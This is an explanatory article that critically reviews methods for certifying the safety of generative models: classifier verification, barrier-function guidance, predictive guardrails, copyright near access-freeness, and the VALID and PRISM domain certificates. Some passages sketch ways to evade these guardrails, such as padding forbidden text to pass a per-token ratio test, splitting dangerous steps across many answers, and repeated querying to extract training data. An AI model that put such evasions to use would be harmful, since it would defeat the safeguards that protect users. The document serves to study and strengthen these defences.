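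A fourth harmful prompt at (0.5, 1) would score 0.38, so the classifier would miss it. Any box that contains this prompt has a lowest score of 0.38 or less, so no rotation can make the box pass.

### Replacing the box with a bell curve

A corner can make a box fail even if harmful prompts almost never land near it. The second method in *Beyond Red-Teaming* takes account of how likely each part of the space is. It fits a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to the harmful vectors. If this distribution has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then z also follows a bell curve, with mean m = w·μ + b and variance s² = wᵀΣw. The share of the modelled harmful prompts that the classifier flags is

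coverage = 1 − Φ( (ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − m) / s )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. With m = 1.2 and s = 1, the coverage is 88% at a threshold of 0.5 and 99.9% at 0.13. If one Gaussian doesn't fit well, the method can use a mixture of several and take the weighted average of their coverages.

### What the three classifiers showed

The researchers trained three classifiers, based on the older language models BERT and GPT-2 and the larger Llama-3.1-8B. They built the regions from 10,000 harmful exchanges in Toxigen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech. They set the thresholds using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The standard threshold balances misses against false alarms, and the cautious one is the lowest score among the 100 harmful prompts, though for Llama the two are the same.

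| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, standard / cautious | 0.48 / 0.13 | 0.37 / 0.15 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Single box and clustered boxes | All fail | All fail | All fail |
| Gaussian coverage, standard / cautious | 55% / 100% | 90% / 98% | 80% / 80% |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful exchanges | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Harmless prompts flagged out of 100, standard / cautious | 6 / 59 | 25 / 83 | 3 / 3 |

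*Beyond Red-Teaming* presents the failure of every box as mathematical proof that current defences lack deterministic guarantees. But for each classifier, at least one of the 10,000 harmful exchanges scored below both thresholds. A single box round all of them contains that exchange and has to fail, like the box with the fourth prompt in the example. The researchers could have learned this by running the classifier on the 10,000 exchanges, which they did afterwards. (Failure isn't quite automatic for the clustered boxes, because the clustering method can leave isolated points out.)

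They reply that the low-scoring exchanges show the failures are not "mere artifacts of geometric over-approximation". This is true, since the classifiers do miss harmful text, but the ordinary test found those misses. An operator would learn more from a box if the classifier first flagged every known harmful prompt. A failing corner would then reveal a possible weakness that no test had found, and a passing box would cover prompts that nobody had tried.

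A failing corner may not correspond to any text. The standard version of BERT uses vectors with 768 dimensions, so a box has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, or about 10²³¹. The researchers acknowledge that they can't turn a failing corner back into a prompt, so an operator can't tell whether the weakness is real.

Even when a box passes, the guarantee may be weak, because it only limits the classifier's miss rate to the share of harmful prompts that land outside the box. The researchers tested this by building boxes from 9,900 exchanges and checking how many of another 100 landed inside. Llama's single box contained only 23% of them, so a successful proof would still have allowed a miss rate of about 77%. By comparison, running the classifier on 100 fresh harmful prompts and finding no misses would limit the miss rate to 3.6% with 95% confidence, by the Clopper-Pearson method. GPT-2's box contained 83% of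 the harmful exchanges but also many harmless ones, so a proof that the classifier flags everything in that box would also prove that it wrongly flags those harmless exchanges.

The Gaussian results have other problems. The paper calls BERT's coverage at the cautious threshold of 0.13 "perfect", yet one harmful exchange scored only 0.070. Part of a Gaussian curve lies below any threshold, so the coverage can't be exactly 100%. The published figure of 1.00 is rounded, and the miss rate could be as high as 0.5%, or 50 in 10,000. The lowest score among 10,000 exchanges is also below the lowest among 100, as expected from a larger sample. Any classifier would have full coverage with a threshold of zero, and even at 0.13 BERT flagged 59 of the 100 harmless prompts.

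The Gaussian may be unnecessary. Each of the 10,000 exchanges has a score, so the researchers could count how many exceed the threshold and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, which assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution. The direct counts they report don't match the Gaussian well. At the standard threshold, BERT flagged 86 of the 100 harmful test prompts, but its Gaussian coverage is 55%. Either those 100 prompts were unusually easy or the Gaussian fits badly. *Beyond Red-Teaming* states that "no error bars are applicable" because the calculation is deterministic, but a different sample of harmful exchanges would produce a different Gaussian.

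Both methods verify only the last layer. The proofs don't limit where the rest of the model places a text, so an attacker can reword a request until its vector leaves the region and the theorem no longer applies. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and also note that the certificates don't cover kinds of harm missing from the examples. Regions built from hate speech, for instance, offer no protection against wrong doses. For Llama, they had to use a Gaussian that ignores correlations between dimensions, because one that includes them needs far more examples than dimensions.

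The method's proof for boxes is correct, the classifier needs no changes, and the whole project took about four hours of GPU time. An operator could reasonably use the method as a quick extra check after ordinary testing.

### Generators whose outputs are vectors

Image and motion generators don't have the embedding gap in the same form, because their output is itself a vector. Every point in a region is a possible output, so a proof about the region applies directly to what the model generates. Gadginmath and colleagues rely on this to guarantee that the finished sample x has a non-negative score h(x).

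Their method works with generators that start from random noise and turn it into an image or a movement over many small steps. The noise almost always violates the constraint, and forcing it to comply at once would ruin the result. So the method adds an allowance ε, which is large enough at the start to admit the noise and shrinks to zero by the last step. At every step, the sample must satisfy

h(x) + ε ≥ 0

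If h(x) is −8 at the start, the allowance might begin at 8.1. If the allowance then shrinks to 0 at a steady rate, h(x) has to be at least −4.05 halfway through and at least 0 at the end. The permitted region narrows around the sample as the noise disappears.

Write H for h(x) + ε. At each step, the software draws the random noise for that step and then applies the smallest push that ensures

H after the step ≥ (1 − αΔt) · H before the step

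Here Δt is the step length and α is a constant, chosen so that αΔt is at most 1. H starts at zero or above, and no step can make it negative. The allowance is zero at the end, so h(x) ≥ 0 there. The argument holds for every run and any shape of permitted region. A function h that meets these requirements is called a *barrier function*.

For most scores, the software can't solve this condition exactly, so it treats h as linear at each step. Gadginmath and colleagues don't prove a limit on the accumulated error. In one image test, the largest error in a single step was between 5.8 and 22.7, depending on how the allowance shrank, while the tolerance for a finished pixel was 0.005. They report that every finished sample in their tests still met its constraint, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. An operator who needs certainty can compute h for each finished sample and discard any sample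 for which h is negative.

The experiments covered three kinds of output. The first was the path of a Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly shape. The score h was a tolerance of 0.001 minus the average squared amount by which the path violated the equations. Without guidance, the generator produced a convincing butterfly-shaped path that was not the solution for the given starting point, but guidance kept the path close to the true solution.

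In the second experiment, the researchers used guidance to place a particular window at a particular spot in pictures of bedrooms. The window came out correctly, and the rest of the picture varied about 10% less than without guidance. When they turned off guidance for the last 30% of the process, the window kept its general appearance but lost its finer lines.

In the third experiment, a robot arm pushed a T-shaped block into position. Over 100 episodes, the unguided arm broke the limit on jerky movement an average of 14 times per episode, and the guided arm never did. Both performed the task equally well, but guidance raised the computing time per sample from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

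A second theorem is meant to limit how much the pushes change the generator's output distribution, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions with and without them. But its proof treats the noise as still random after the software has read its value. The smallest push moves a sample outside the permitted region exactly onto the region's boundary, where the unguided generator has zero probability of landing. If this can happen in the last step, the divergence is infinite. The safety proof doesn't depend on this theorem.

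The guarantee loses most of its value when h is a learned score. Gadginmath and colleagues found this with inappropriate images when they tried neural classifiers and CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. The same specification gap would be hard to avoid for health advice, because dangerous advice, unlike jerky movement, has no known formula.

The method also had trouble with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on a compressed version of the image and decodes it at the end. The window appeared in the right place but was blurred and had the wrong colours. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which can't be reversed exactly. That explanation seems incomplete, because they calculated h from the decoded image, so that image would have met the constraint if h had been non-negative at the end. More likely, the straight-line approximation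 broke down, or no compressed image decodes to exactly that window.

### Predicting the consequences

The scores and regions so far depend on the text or image itself, but advice does its harm through what happens afterwards. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, borrow a method from control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as aircraft and robots. They start with a safety margin ℓ, which measures how far the world is from failure. For a car, ℓ might be the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road. The safety value of a situation is

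V = max over strategies ( min over all future times of ℓ )

V measures how close the system will come to failing, even if it does everything it can to avoid it, and is negative if failure is unavoidable. A car 20 metres from a wall may already have a negative V because it can no longer turn in time. The AI system can't observe the world directly, so the guardrail estimates V from a latent state, the model's internal representation of the descriptions it has received. It also estimates a value for each action the system proposes. If the value is positive, the guardrail allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the safest action it can find.

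A shopping example shows why looking ahead matters. Suppose an assistant must bring an $80 basket under $50 by removing only two items, and the two most expensive items cost $20 and $15. If it removes a $5 item first, the lowest total it can reach is $55, so that action has a value of −5. If it removes the $20 item first, it can reach $45, so the value is +5. A guardrail that checked only the next step would detect a lower total in both cases.

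Most guardrails refuse when they detect danger, but a refusal can itself be harmful. If someone tells the health chatbot that they have just swallowed a whole packet of paracetamol, the safe response is to tell them to get emergency care at once. A guardrail that only blocks answers would leave that person without this advice.

If the guardrail computed V exactly and the world were fully predictable, a system that started with a positive V could always avoid failure. Pandya and colleagues train a small Llama model to approximate V through trial and error in a simulator, and they don't prove a limit on how far off the approximation can be. Their equation for uncertain situations also averages over what might happen next. An action with equal chances of leading to a value of +3 or −1 has an average of +1, so the guardrail could allow it even though it leads to failure half the time. The evidence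 that the method works is therefore empirical.

In simulated driving, the system reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A guardrail with access to the exact positions of everything succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting, succeeded in 39.5%. The trained guardrail almost never mistook a safe action for an unsafe one, but it recognized the danger in only 56% of cases where its own recovery attempt was going to fail. Pandya and colleagues note that it overestimates its ability to recover.

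They also trained a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail classifier, on the driving task. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action, whereas a real car would still be on the road after a refusal. A safety benchmark that counts every refusal as a success would have ranked it first, even though the system with this guardrail reached its goal no more often than the system without one.

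The shopping test used eight different baskets. The trained guardrail and GPT-4o each kept seven within budget, and an unguarded Llama model kept five. With so few baskets, the 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals are wide (47% to 99.7% for seven successes and 24% to 91% for five), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A third test is closer to the health chatbot, because the AI system gave advice and a driver, played by another language model, acted on it. The researchers told the guardrail which way to steer, so the test mainly measured whether it could persuade the driver. The driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% when the guardrail stepped in at dangerous moments. For a driver that followed only urgent-sounding advice, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. In that case, the guardrail learned to describe the danger and write the recommended action in capital letters.

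The method needs a fixed definition of failure and a simulator that reliably detects it. Driving simulators can detect failure because a collision is obvious and follows its cause within seconds. A health service would need to simulate what patients do with the advice and what happens to their bodies over the following months. Any mistake in that simulation, such as a missing drug interaction, would probably carry over to the guardrail.

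## Limiting a model by a reference model

Nearly all the guarantees so far depend on a judge, a formula or a simulator to recognise harm. An operator who trusts a second model can instead use it as a reference, and prevent the chatbot from giving any answer much more probability than the reference model does. If the reference model almost never writes unsafe text, the chatbot will rarely write it either, whatever the user types. This holds even for unsafe text that nobody would recognise as unsafe.

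### From one text to the whole unsafe set

Let ref(y|x) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x. The *maximum log-ratio divergence* of the chatbot from the reference model on that prompt is

D(x) = max over y of log₂ [ p(y|x) / ref(y|x) ]

where y ranges over every answer the chatbot can give. If D(x) is at most k, then p(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏ · ref(y|x) for each of those answers. Adding up this inequality over all the answers in the unsafe set U gives

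p(U|x) ≤ 2ᵏ · ref(U|x)

The chatbot's risk is therefore at most 2ᵏ times the reference model's. The factor of 1,000 in the earlier limit for the health chatbot corresponds to a k of about 10. Here too, somebody has to argue separately that the reference model's risk is tiny.

The maximum in the definition is essential, because an average can stay small even when a harmful answer becomes much more likely. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a more common measure, averages the log-ratio over the chatbot's answers. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful text a probability of one in a billion and the chatbot gives it 1%, with the probabilities of all other answers scaled down slightly to compensate. The harmful text has become ten million times more likely, yet the average log-ratio is only about 0.22 bits.

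### An idea from copyright

Someone who uses an AI system to write code or draw a picture can't easily tell whether the result closely copies a work in the training data. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) looked for a guarantee against this. Under American law, a copyright plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues therefore used a model trained without access to the work as their reference. They call a model *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work, its divergence from the reference model for that work is at most k.

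Copyright suits this approach because there is good reason to think the reference model is safe. A model that has never seen a page of a novel has almost no chance of writing that page by accident, and the chance shrinks exponentially with the length of the page. The exception is a prompt that contains the page and asks the model to repeat it. Vyas and colleagues accept this case and compare it to pasting text into a word processor.

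Training a separate reference model for every copyrighted work would be far too expensive. Their construction needs only two models. It splits the training data into halves so that each work appears in only one, and trains a model on each half, q₁ and q₂. For any given work, at least one of the two models has never seen it. The combined model is

p(y|x) = min{ q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x) } / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the minimum over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Since the minimum is never larger than either q₁ or q₂, the combined model's divergence from each is at most log₂(1/Z(x)). Z(x) measures how much the two models overlap. It is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they have no answers in common.

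Suppose q₁ has memorised one poem and recites it half the time, q₂ does the same with another poem, and otherwise both models behave identically. Neither model recites the other's poem, so the minimum of their probabilities is zero for both poems, and the combined model never recites either. The overlap Z is one half, and k is 1 bit.

Computing the minimum over all possible answers is usually impractical, so Vyas and colleagues also give a version that uses rejection. A model trained on all the data drafts answers until one has a log-ratio of at most k against both q₁ and q₂, and the software returns that one. If the software accepts a share ν of drafts, the divergence is at most k + log₂(1/ν), because discarding drafts makes the remaining ones more probable. For example, if it accepts half the drafts, the bound is k + 1 bits.

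Vyas and colleagues tested this version on an image generator. They added many copies of two pictures, which they treated as copyrighted, to a collection of 50,000 small images. The ordinary generator often reproduced them. With k = 500, the software rejected 3.5% of the drafts, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. They estimate that a reference model would produce any particular image with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so even after multiplying by 2⁵⁰⁰, the limit on the probability of an exact copy is below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. That estimate doesn't cover close copies, which can also infringe copyright.

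For language models, they applied the minimum to one token at a time. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either of its parts. For models with 350 million parameters, the average k per token was only 7% of the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. From this they argue that the probability of copying should fall exponentially with the length of the text, assuming k stays close to its average on every prompt. They acknowledge that this assumption won't strictly hold.

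The construction also assumes that each work appears in only one training example. If a work may appear in up to m examples, the method needs to split the training data into m + 1 separate parts and train a model on each. Popular works appear in thousands of quotations, reviews and pirated copies, so m can be very large.

### How a near access-free model can still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) gives two separate proofs that a model can satisfy the definition and still reproduce its training data word for word. Each proof exposes a different weakness in the definition.

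The first uses a single prompt. Copyright protects the way an author expresses ideas but not the ideas themselves, so anyone may describe the plot of a novel in their own words. Cohen imagines a training method that stores each work under a short description of its ideas and returns the work whenever a user types that description. Suppose one work is in the first half of the data and nothing else in the data matches its description. Then q₁ returns the work with probability 1. The other model was not trained on the work and gives it a probability of, say, 10⁻⁵⁰.

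The minimum of the two models' probabilities is 10⁻⁵⁰ for the work and 0 for everything else. The sum of these minimums, Z, is therefore also 10⁻⁵⁰, and dividing by it gives the work a probability of 1. The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, but k is 166 bits on this prompt, so the theorem limits the work's probability only to 2¹⁶⁶ × 10⁻⁵⁰, or about 1. A small average k does not prevent this, because k can still be large on the prompts that matter most, where one model has memorised something and the other hasn't.

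Cohen's second proof shows that requiring the same small k for every prompt isn't enough either. Its reference model is a fair coin, which can't infringe anything. The near access-free model answers questions of the form "What is bit number j?" by flipping a coin slightly biased towards bit j of the training data. With k = 0.1, the biased coin gives the correct bit 53.6% of the time.

No single answer copies anything. But a user who asks the same question about 5,300 times and takes the majority answer will almost certainly learn the bit. A text of 1,000 characters has 8,000 bits, so the user can recover all of it with about 42 million questions, with probability above 99%. A real company would probably notice so many questions. With a larger k, each answer can reveal more, and the user needs far fewer questions.

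The second weakness matters for the health chatbot only if harm can build up over several answers. For example, a user can get around the guarantee by collecting the steps of a dangerous procedure from twenty answers that are each harmless.

Cohen also reviews experimental evidence from Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who attacked a near access-free image generator by sampling repeatedly and keeping the image most similar to the target. This raised the rate of infringing images from 0.40% to 13.64% when the prompt was the target's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when the prompts were optimised for the purpose. The theorem doesn't directly apply to their generator, because it accepted a fixed share of the drafts instead of using a fixed k. Cohen still considers the results strong evidence of a weakness, but adds that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings.

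### Clean rooms and differential privacy

Cohen calls a training method *tainted* if one fixed strategy lets a user copy a work from any training set, knowing only the work's unprotected ideas. The strategy has to work for every possible training set, so it can't contain the protected text, and the copying therefore can't be the user's fault. Both of Cohen's constructions are tainted, and a good definition of copyright protection should exclude them.

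The replacement takes its name from a practice in reverse engineering. Engineers in a *clean room* build a compatible version of a product from a description of what it does, without ever seeing the product. Cohen applies the same idea to a user and a model. A user is *β-blameless* if, for every copyrighted work, they would have at most probability β of producing something substantially similar to it had the provider trained the model without that work or anything derived from it. The same limit covers works that the training data doesn't draw on at all. A training method is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user of the real model copies with probability at most κ.

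This definition applies to what the user finally produces, after any number of prompts and with any background knowledge. Unlike near access-freeness, it therefore covers repeated questions and prompts built from ideas.

A training method can satisfy the definition through *differential privacy*, a standard that researchers developed to protect personal data. It requires that adding or removing any one training item hardly changes the probability of any outcome S of the training:

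P[S with the item] ≤ e^ε · P[S without the item] + δ

This is again a limit on a ratio of probabilities, with a small extra allowance δ, but it applies to the trained model as a whole instead of a single answer. The same limit holds whatever a user does with the model afterwards, including asking it 42 million questions.

Cohen's theorem also needs a *golden* dataset, in which at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. Otherwise, removing one item would not remove the work. If the data draws on N copyrighted works, the training method is (κ, β)-clean for

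κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

The factor N appears because the proof adds up the risk over all the works. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the factor in front of β is about 30 million. A novelist who wants a risk of at most one in a billion therefore has to be blameless to within 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and a wedding toast writer who accepts a 10% risk needs 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. (Cohen gives 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶, but the theorem's formula is stricter.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can reach 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, so the toast is a borderline case and the novelist could not use the model at the chosen risk level.

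Cohen acknowledges serious practical obstacles. A golden dataset of tens of thousands of items, which might be enough to fine-tune a model, seems feasible but expensive. Cohen calls building one large enough to train a model from scratch "hopeless". Nobody, including the user, can check whether the user is blameless. Cohen's main reason for believing that people can be blameless is that every day they avoid copying the copyrighted works that surround them.

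### The legal objections

A mathematical limit on copying does not settle who would win in court. Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, object that near access-freeness rests on a legal mistake, because it is no defence that the defendant would have copied the work from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that the envisioned defence fails. If the training data contained the work, the user had access to it through the model, and a low probability of copying doesn't help once a copy exists. Cohen thinks any protection the method gives comes from making similar outputs rare. Vyas and colleagues had left open whether courts would accept their approach.

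Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran raise a broader objection to both near access-freeness and differential privacy. They argue that such rules are too strict in some ways, because they also restrict ideas, works in the public domain and fair use. They find the rules too lenient in other ways, because a protected passage may appear in many other works, so removing the original changes little. Cohen accepts both points but gives the second more weight, because a rule that is too strict can still prevent infringement and one that is too lenient can't. This is why the theorem requires golden data.

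American courts also generally hold people liable for infringement whether or not they intended it. Cohen thinks this can be unjust when a user cannot know that an output is a copy, and proposes that the provider pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts could check how often the work appears, but nobody could reconstruct how careful the user was.

Instead of splitting the data, a developer can train a single reference model on vetted text. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) combines a strong model trained on unchecked data with a safe one trained only on permissively licensed text, and limits the total divergence from the safe model over the whole answer for every prompt. Vyas and colleagues had suggested a reference model of this kind. Cohen warns that licensed text can still contain protected material. A licensed parody, for example, may include protected passages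 from the original, which a model could learn and then copy without permission.

### A guide that never sees the prompt

Emde and colleagues adapted the rejection method to keep a chatbot on its topic. In their method, VALID, the reference model is a small language model, called the guide, G, trained only on text from the permitted domain, such as medical answers. A large general model, L, writes the answers.

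When a user sends prompt x, L drafts an answer y of N tokens. The software computes L(y|x), the probability that L gave to this draft, and G(y), the probability that the guide would write the same text without having seen any prompt. It returns the draft if

log₂ [ L(y|x) / G(y) ] ≤ k · N

and otherwise asks L for another. After T rejected drafts, the system abstains.

Write M for the whole system. The theorem is that for every prompt x and every text y,

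M(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · T · G(y)

On any one try, the system can return y only if L drafts it and the test accepts it. L drafts it with probability L(y|x), and the test accepts it only if L(y|x) is at most 2ᵏᴺ · G(y). So the probability of returning y on that try is at most 2ᵏᴺ · G(y). Since there are at most T tries, the probability of returning y at all is at most T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y).

The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so the prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side and can't change G(y). In near access-freeness, the reference model does take the prompt as input, so a clever prompt might make it produce unwanted output.

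Under this test, an attacker who wants one particular off-topic text can get it only with a prompt that makes L unlikely to write it, so the attack has a low probability of success. Emde and colleagues give the example of "The cow drinks milk", which is off topic for a medical chatbot. If the user orders L to repeat the sentence, L(y|x) is close to 1, the ratio is very large and the software rejects the draft.

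The allowance grows with the length of the answer because the ratio does too, even for good answers. Suppose L gives each token of a good medical answer a probability of 0.1, and the guide gives it 0.05. The ratio doubles with every token and reaches 1,024 after ten tokens. A fixed limit such as p(y|x) ≤ 1000 · G(y), from the earlier health chatbot example, would reject every such answer of ten tokens or more. Part of the ratio also arises because the guide doesn't take the question as input, and an answer about ibuprofen is much more probable after a question about ibuprofen than without one.

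### What VALID achieved in tests

Emde and colleagues tried three domains: Shakespeare's plays, computer science news, and medical questions. For the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. They trained the guide on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a collection based on medical research papers, and on answers that L generated. The forbidden texts were answers to general-knowledge questions on other topics.

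They set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of the on-topic answers. In all three domains, the per-text bound was then below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic answers. In the medical test, the median bound was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that L gave the same answer on an ordinary prompt.

The remaining 5% matter because a *domain certificate*, as Emde and colleagues define it, is the largest per-text bound among all the forbidden texts. Lowering it to 10⁻⁵ in the medical test meant rejecting 15% of the on-topic answers. If the health chatbot rejected the same share, it would leave about 130,000 requests a day unanswered.

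Certification lowered the score on the PubMedQA benchmark, where a question counted as correct if L chose the right option and VALID accepted the benchmark's own written answer. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. Allowing five tries roughly halved the share of wrongly rejected answers at most settings, while raising the bound by a factor of only 5.

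VALID can check whether an answer sounds medical, but not whether it suits the question. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns but a bad one to a question about how often to shower. A guide trained on tax advice would accept it in both cases. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answers. They also expect that the guide often can't tell apart similar sentences with opposite meanings, and they describe VALID as "shushing" a model but being unlikely to align it.

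A limit on the log-ratio per token can miss a wrong dose. Suppose a correct answer of 20 tokens has a log-ratio of 40 bits, or 2 bits per token. Then suppose the dose is changed to a dangerous number that is 1,000 times less likely than the correct one under the guide, but equally likely under L because L has been manipulated. The log-ratio rises by about 10 bits, to 2.5 bits per token. With k = 3, the system accepts both answers.

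Averaging over tokens also lets attackers hide forbidden text by padding it. Suppose 20 tokens of forbidden text have a log-ratio of 10 bits each, far above the limit. If the attacker gets L to add 180 tokens of ordinary medical text at 1 bit each, the answer's average falls to 1.9 bits, and the software accepts it. Emde and colleagues discuss a similar attack, in which the user tells L to begin with a string that the guide rates highly. They point out that the attacker can't see the guide's scores, and that the theorem still limits the probability of the resulting text. Both points are true, but the limit applies only to that exact text, and the attacker can pad the forbidden part in countless ways.

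### Why small per-text bounds can add up to nothing

Take k = 3 bits per token, a text of 20 tokens, T = 5 tries, and a guide that gives each token of the text a probability of 0.01. The limit on that text is

2⁶⁰ · 5 · 0.01²⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻²²

At 10 requests a second, a text with this probability would appear about once in five trillion years. But the yearly target covers the whole unsafe set. If all the texts in U have 20 tokens, adding up the per-text bounds gives

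M(U|x) ≤ 2⁶⁰ · 5 · G(U) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸ · G(U)

The chatbot can meet its target only if G(U), the probability that the guide writes unsafe text, is at most 5.5 × 10⁻²⁸, or about one in 2 × 10²⁷.

It doesn't take many unsafe texts to exceed that. Suppose that at each of the 20 positions, 12 tokens keep the text unsafe, and the guide gives each of them a probability of 0.01. Then there are 12²⁰ unsafe texts, each with a limit of 6 × 10⁻²². The guide almost never writes any of them, since G(U) is 0.12²⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Yet the limit on the set is about 2.2. Because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, the theorem would allow the chatbot to give an unsafe answer every time.

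Longer answers make this much worse. At 200 tokens, the factor in front of G(U) is about 2 × 10¹⁸¹. Even k = 3 is a favourable assumption, because k = 5.35 best separated medical answers from others in the tests by Emde and colleagues.

Testing the guide can't close the gap. To show by sampling that G(U) is below 5.5 × 10⁻²⁸, a tester would need around 10²⁸ clean samples and a judge to check them. Sampling the chatbot directly takes 1.7 billion, though the result covers only a population of prompts. The only other way to bound G(U) is a theoretical argument about what the guide can write. Such an argument exists for copyright, since a model can't reproduce a long text it has never seen. No similar argument exists for a health service, because a guide trained on good leaflets has learned all the words it needs to give bad advice.

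Emde and colleagues write down the sum over all forbidden texts but call it intractable, because the set is exponentially large and hard to describe. They instead bound the probability of the worst single text, and since they can't list all the forbidden texts, they look for the worst one in a finite sample. The certificate of 10⁻⁵ therefore applies to each off-topic answer in their test data individually, and other forbidden texts may have looser bounds.

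They recommend a domain certificate of about 10⁻⁹ for their once-a-year example, but this supports the yearly claim only for a set of up to three forbidden texts. A single text with that probability would appear about once every three years. If there are 1,000 such texts, the total probability is 10⁻⁶ per request, or about 315 forbidden responses a year. To keep that to one a year, each text would need a limit of about 3 × 10⁻¹².

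For a finite list of texts, an operator can add up the per-text bounds, and the sum limits the probability of producing anything on the list. This is useful when the harm consists of particular texts, such as a password, a patient's record or a defamatory sentence that a court has banned. VALID can then limit the risk for every possible prompt, which no sampling test can do. The sum doesn't cover paraphrases unless they are also on the list.

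### A better guide

A small guide trained from scratch learns little about language beyond its domain. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead start from a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B. Such a model already gives fairly high probability to text on any subject, so their method, PRISM, trains it further to lower its scores for off-topic text. They used 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects. Off-topic examples are easy to collect, because almost any general chat data will do.

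Of the four methods compared, PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC worked best. PRISM-GA raises the guide's probability for medical answers and lowers it for other answers. PRISM-BC turns the guide into a classifier that scores each answer on whether it is medical.

The table compares these with the original VALID guide and with the pretrained model before further training. The first and last columns give the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The off-topic answers come from real conversations of a kind that wasn't in PRISM's training data.

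| Guide | Spotting off-topic answers | PubMedQA score at 10⁻⁵ | PubMedQA score at 10⁻¹⁰ | Spotting false medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, no further training | 0.187 | not reported | not reported | 0.841 |
| VALID | 0.970 | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0.801 |
| PRISM-GA | 0.996 | 65.5% | 45.1% | 0.835 |
| PRISM-BC | 0.999 | 72.4% | 72.4% | 0.924 |

Without a certificate, the PubMedQA score was 72.5%, so PRISM-BC seems to provide a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰ while barely lowering the score. VALID does much worse here than in the tests by Emde and colleagues, who reported 66.7% and 47.7% for the same two certificates. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues used a wider range of forbidden texts, including chatbot conversations. The worst text in the sample determines the certificate, so a different sample can change it drastically even if the guide stays the same. An operator comparing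 two domain certificates should first check that they refer to the same forbidden texts.

PRISM also detected non-medical text written to look medical more reliably than VALID. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 100 mathematics problems in the form of medical stories. VALID rejected 86 of them, but at that setting it also rejected 17% of the genuine medical answers. PRISM-BC rejected all 100 problems and none of the genuine answers.

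The last column of the table matters most for a health service. Zhang and colleagues reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and had a language model write convincing explanations for the false ones. VALID was worse at detecting these answers than a pretrained model with no medical training. A VALID guide trained on 20,000 examples lowered the limit on a typical off-topic answer by 183 orders of magnitude relative to L's own probability. It lowered the limit on a typical false medical answer by only 0.05 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.1. PRISM-BC lowered that limit by about 6 orders of magnitude, but still rated the false answer as the less suspicious one in about one comparison out of thirteen.

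PRISM-BC also gives up part of what made a reference model attractive. The per-text theorem still holds, because its proof works for any positive score that ignores the prompt. But a classifier's scores, unlike a language model's probabilities, don't have to add up to 1. If the classifier gave a score of 10⁻³⁰ to each of 10⁴⁰ forbidden texts, the scores would add up to 10¹⁰, and the limit on the set would be meaningless even without the factor 2ᵏᴺ. When the guide is a true language model, G(U) is a probability, and an operator can try to argue that it is small. With PRISM-BC, the operator again has to rely on a classifier to recognise harm.

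Each of these methods also depends on a single trusted source, either a clean half of the data or a vetted guide. If that source is unsafe, the inequality still holds but gives no protection. Kalai and colleagues weaken this requirement by combining several models, so that the operator doesn't have to trust any particular one.

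## Sampling where several models agree, or under a hard constraint

Suppose a health service has three chatbots from different developers and believes at least two of them are safe, without knowing which two. *Consensus sampling*, a method from Kalai and colleagues that grew out of the near access-free models of Vyas and colleagues, draws drafts from all three and discards some, which keeps the risk close to that of the safe chatbots. Another method, GUARD, also works by discarding drafts. It needs no trusted model, but it does need a rule that software can check exactly.

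### Keeping drafts that several models support

The operator chooses k models, the number s of them that it assumes to be safe, and the maximum number of drafts, R. For each draft, the software picks one of the k models at random and has it write an answer y. It then computes the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and accepts the draft with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

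If the software rejects R drafts in a row, the system abstains.

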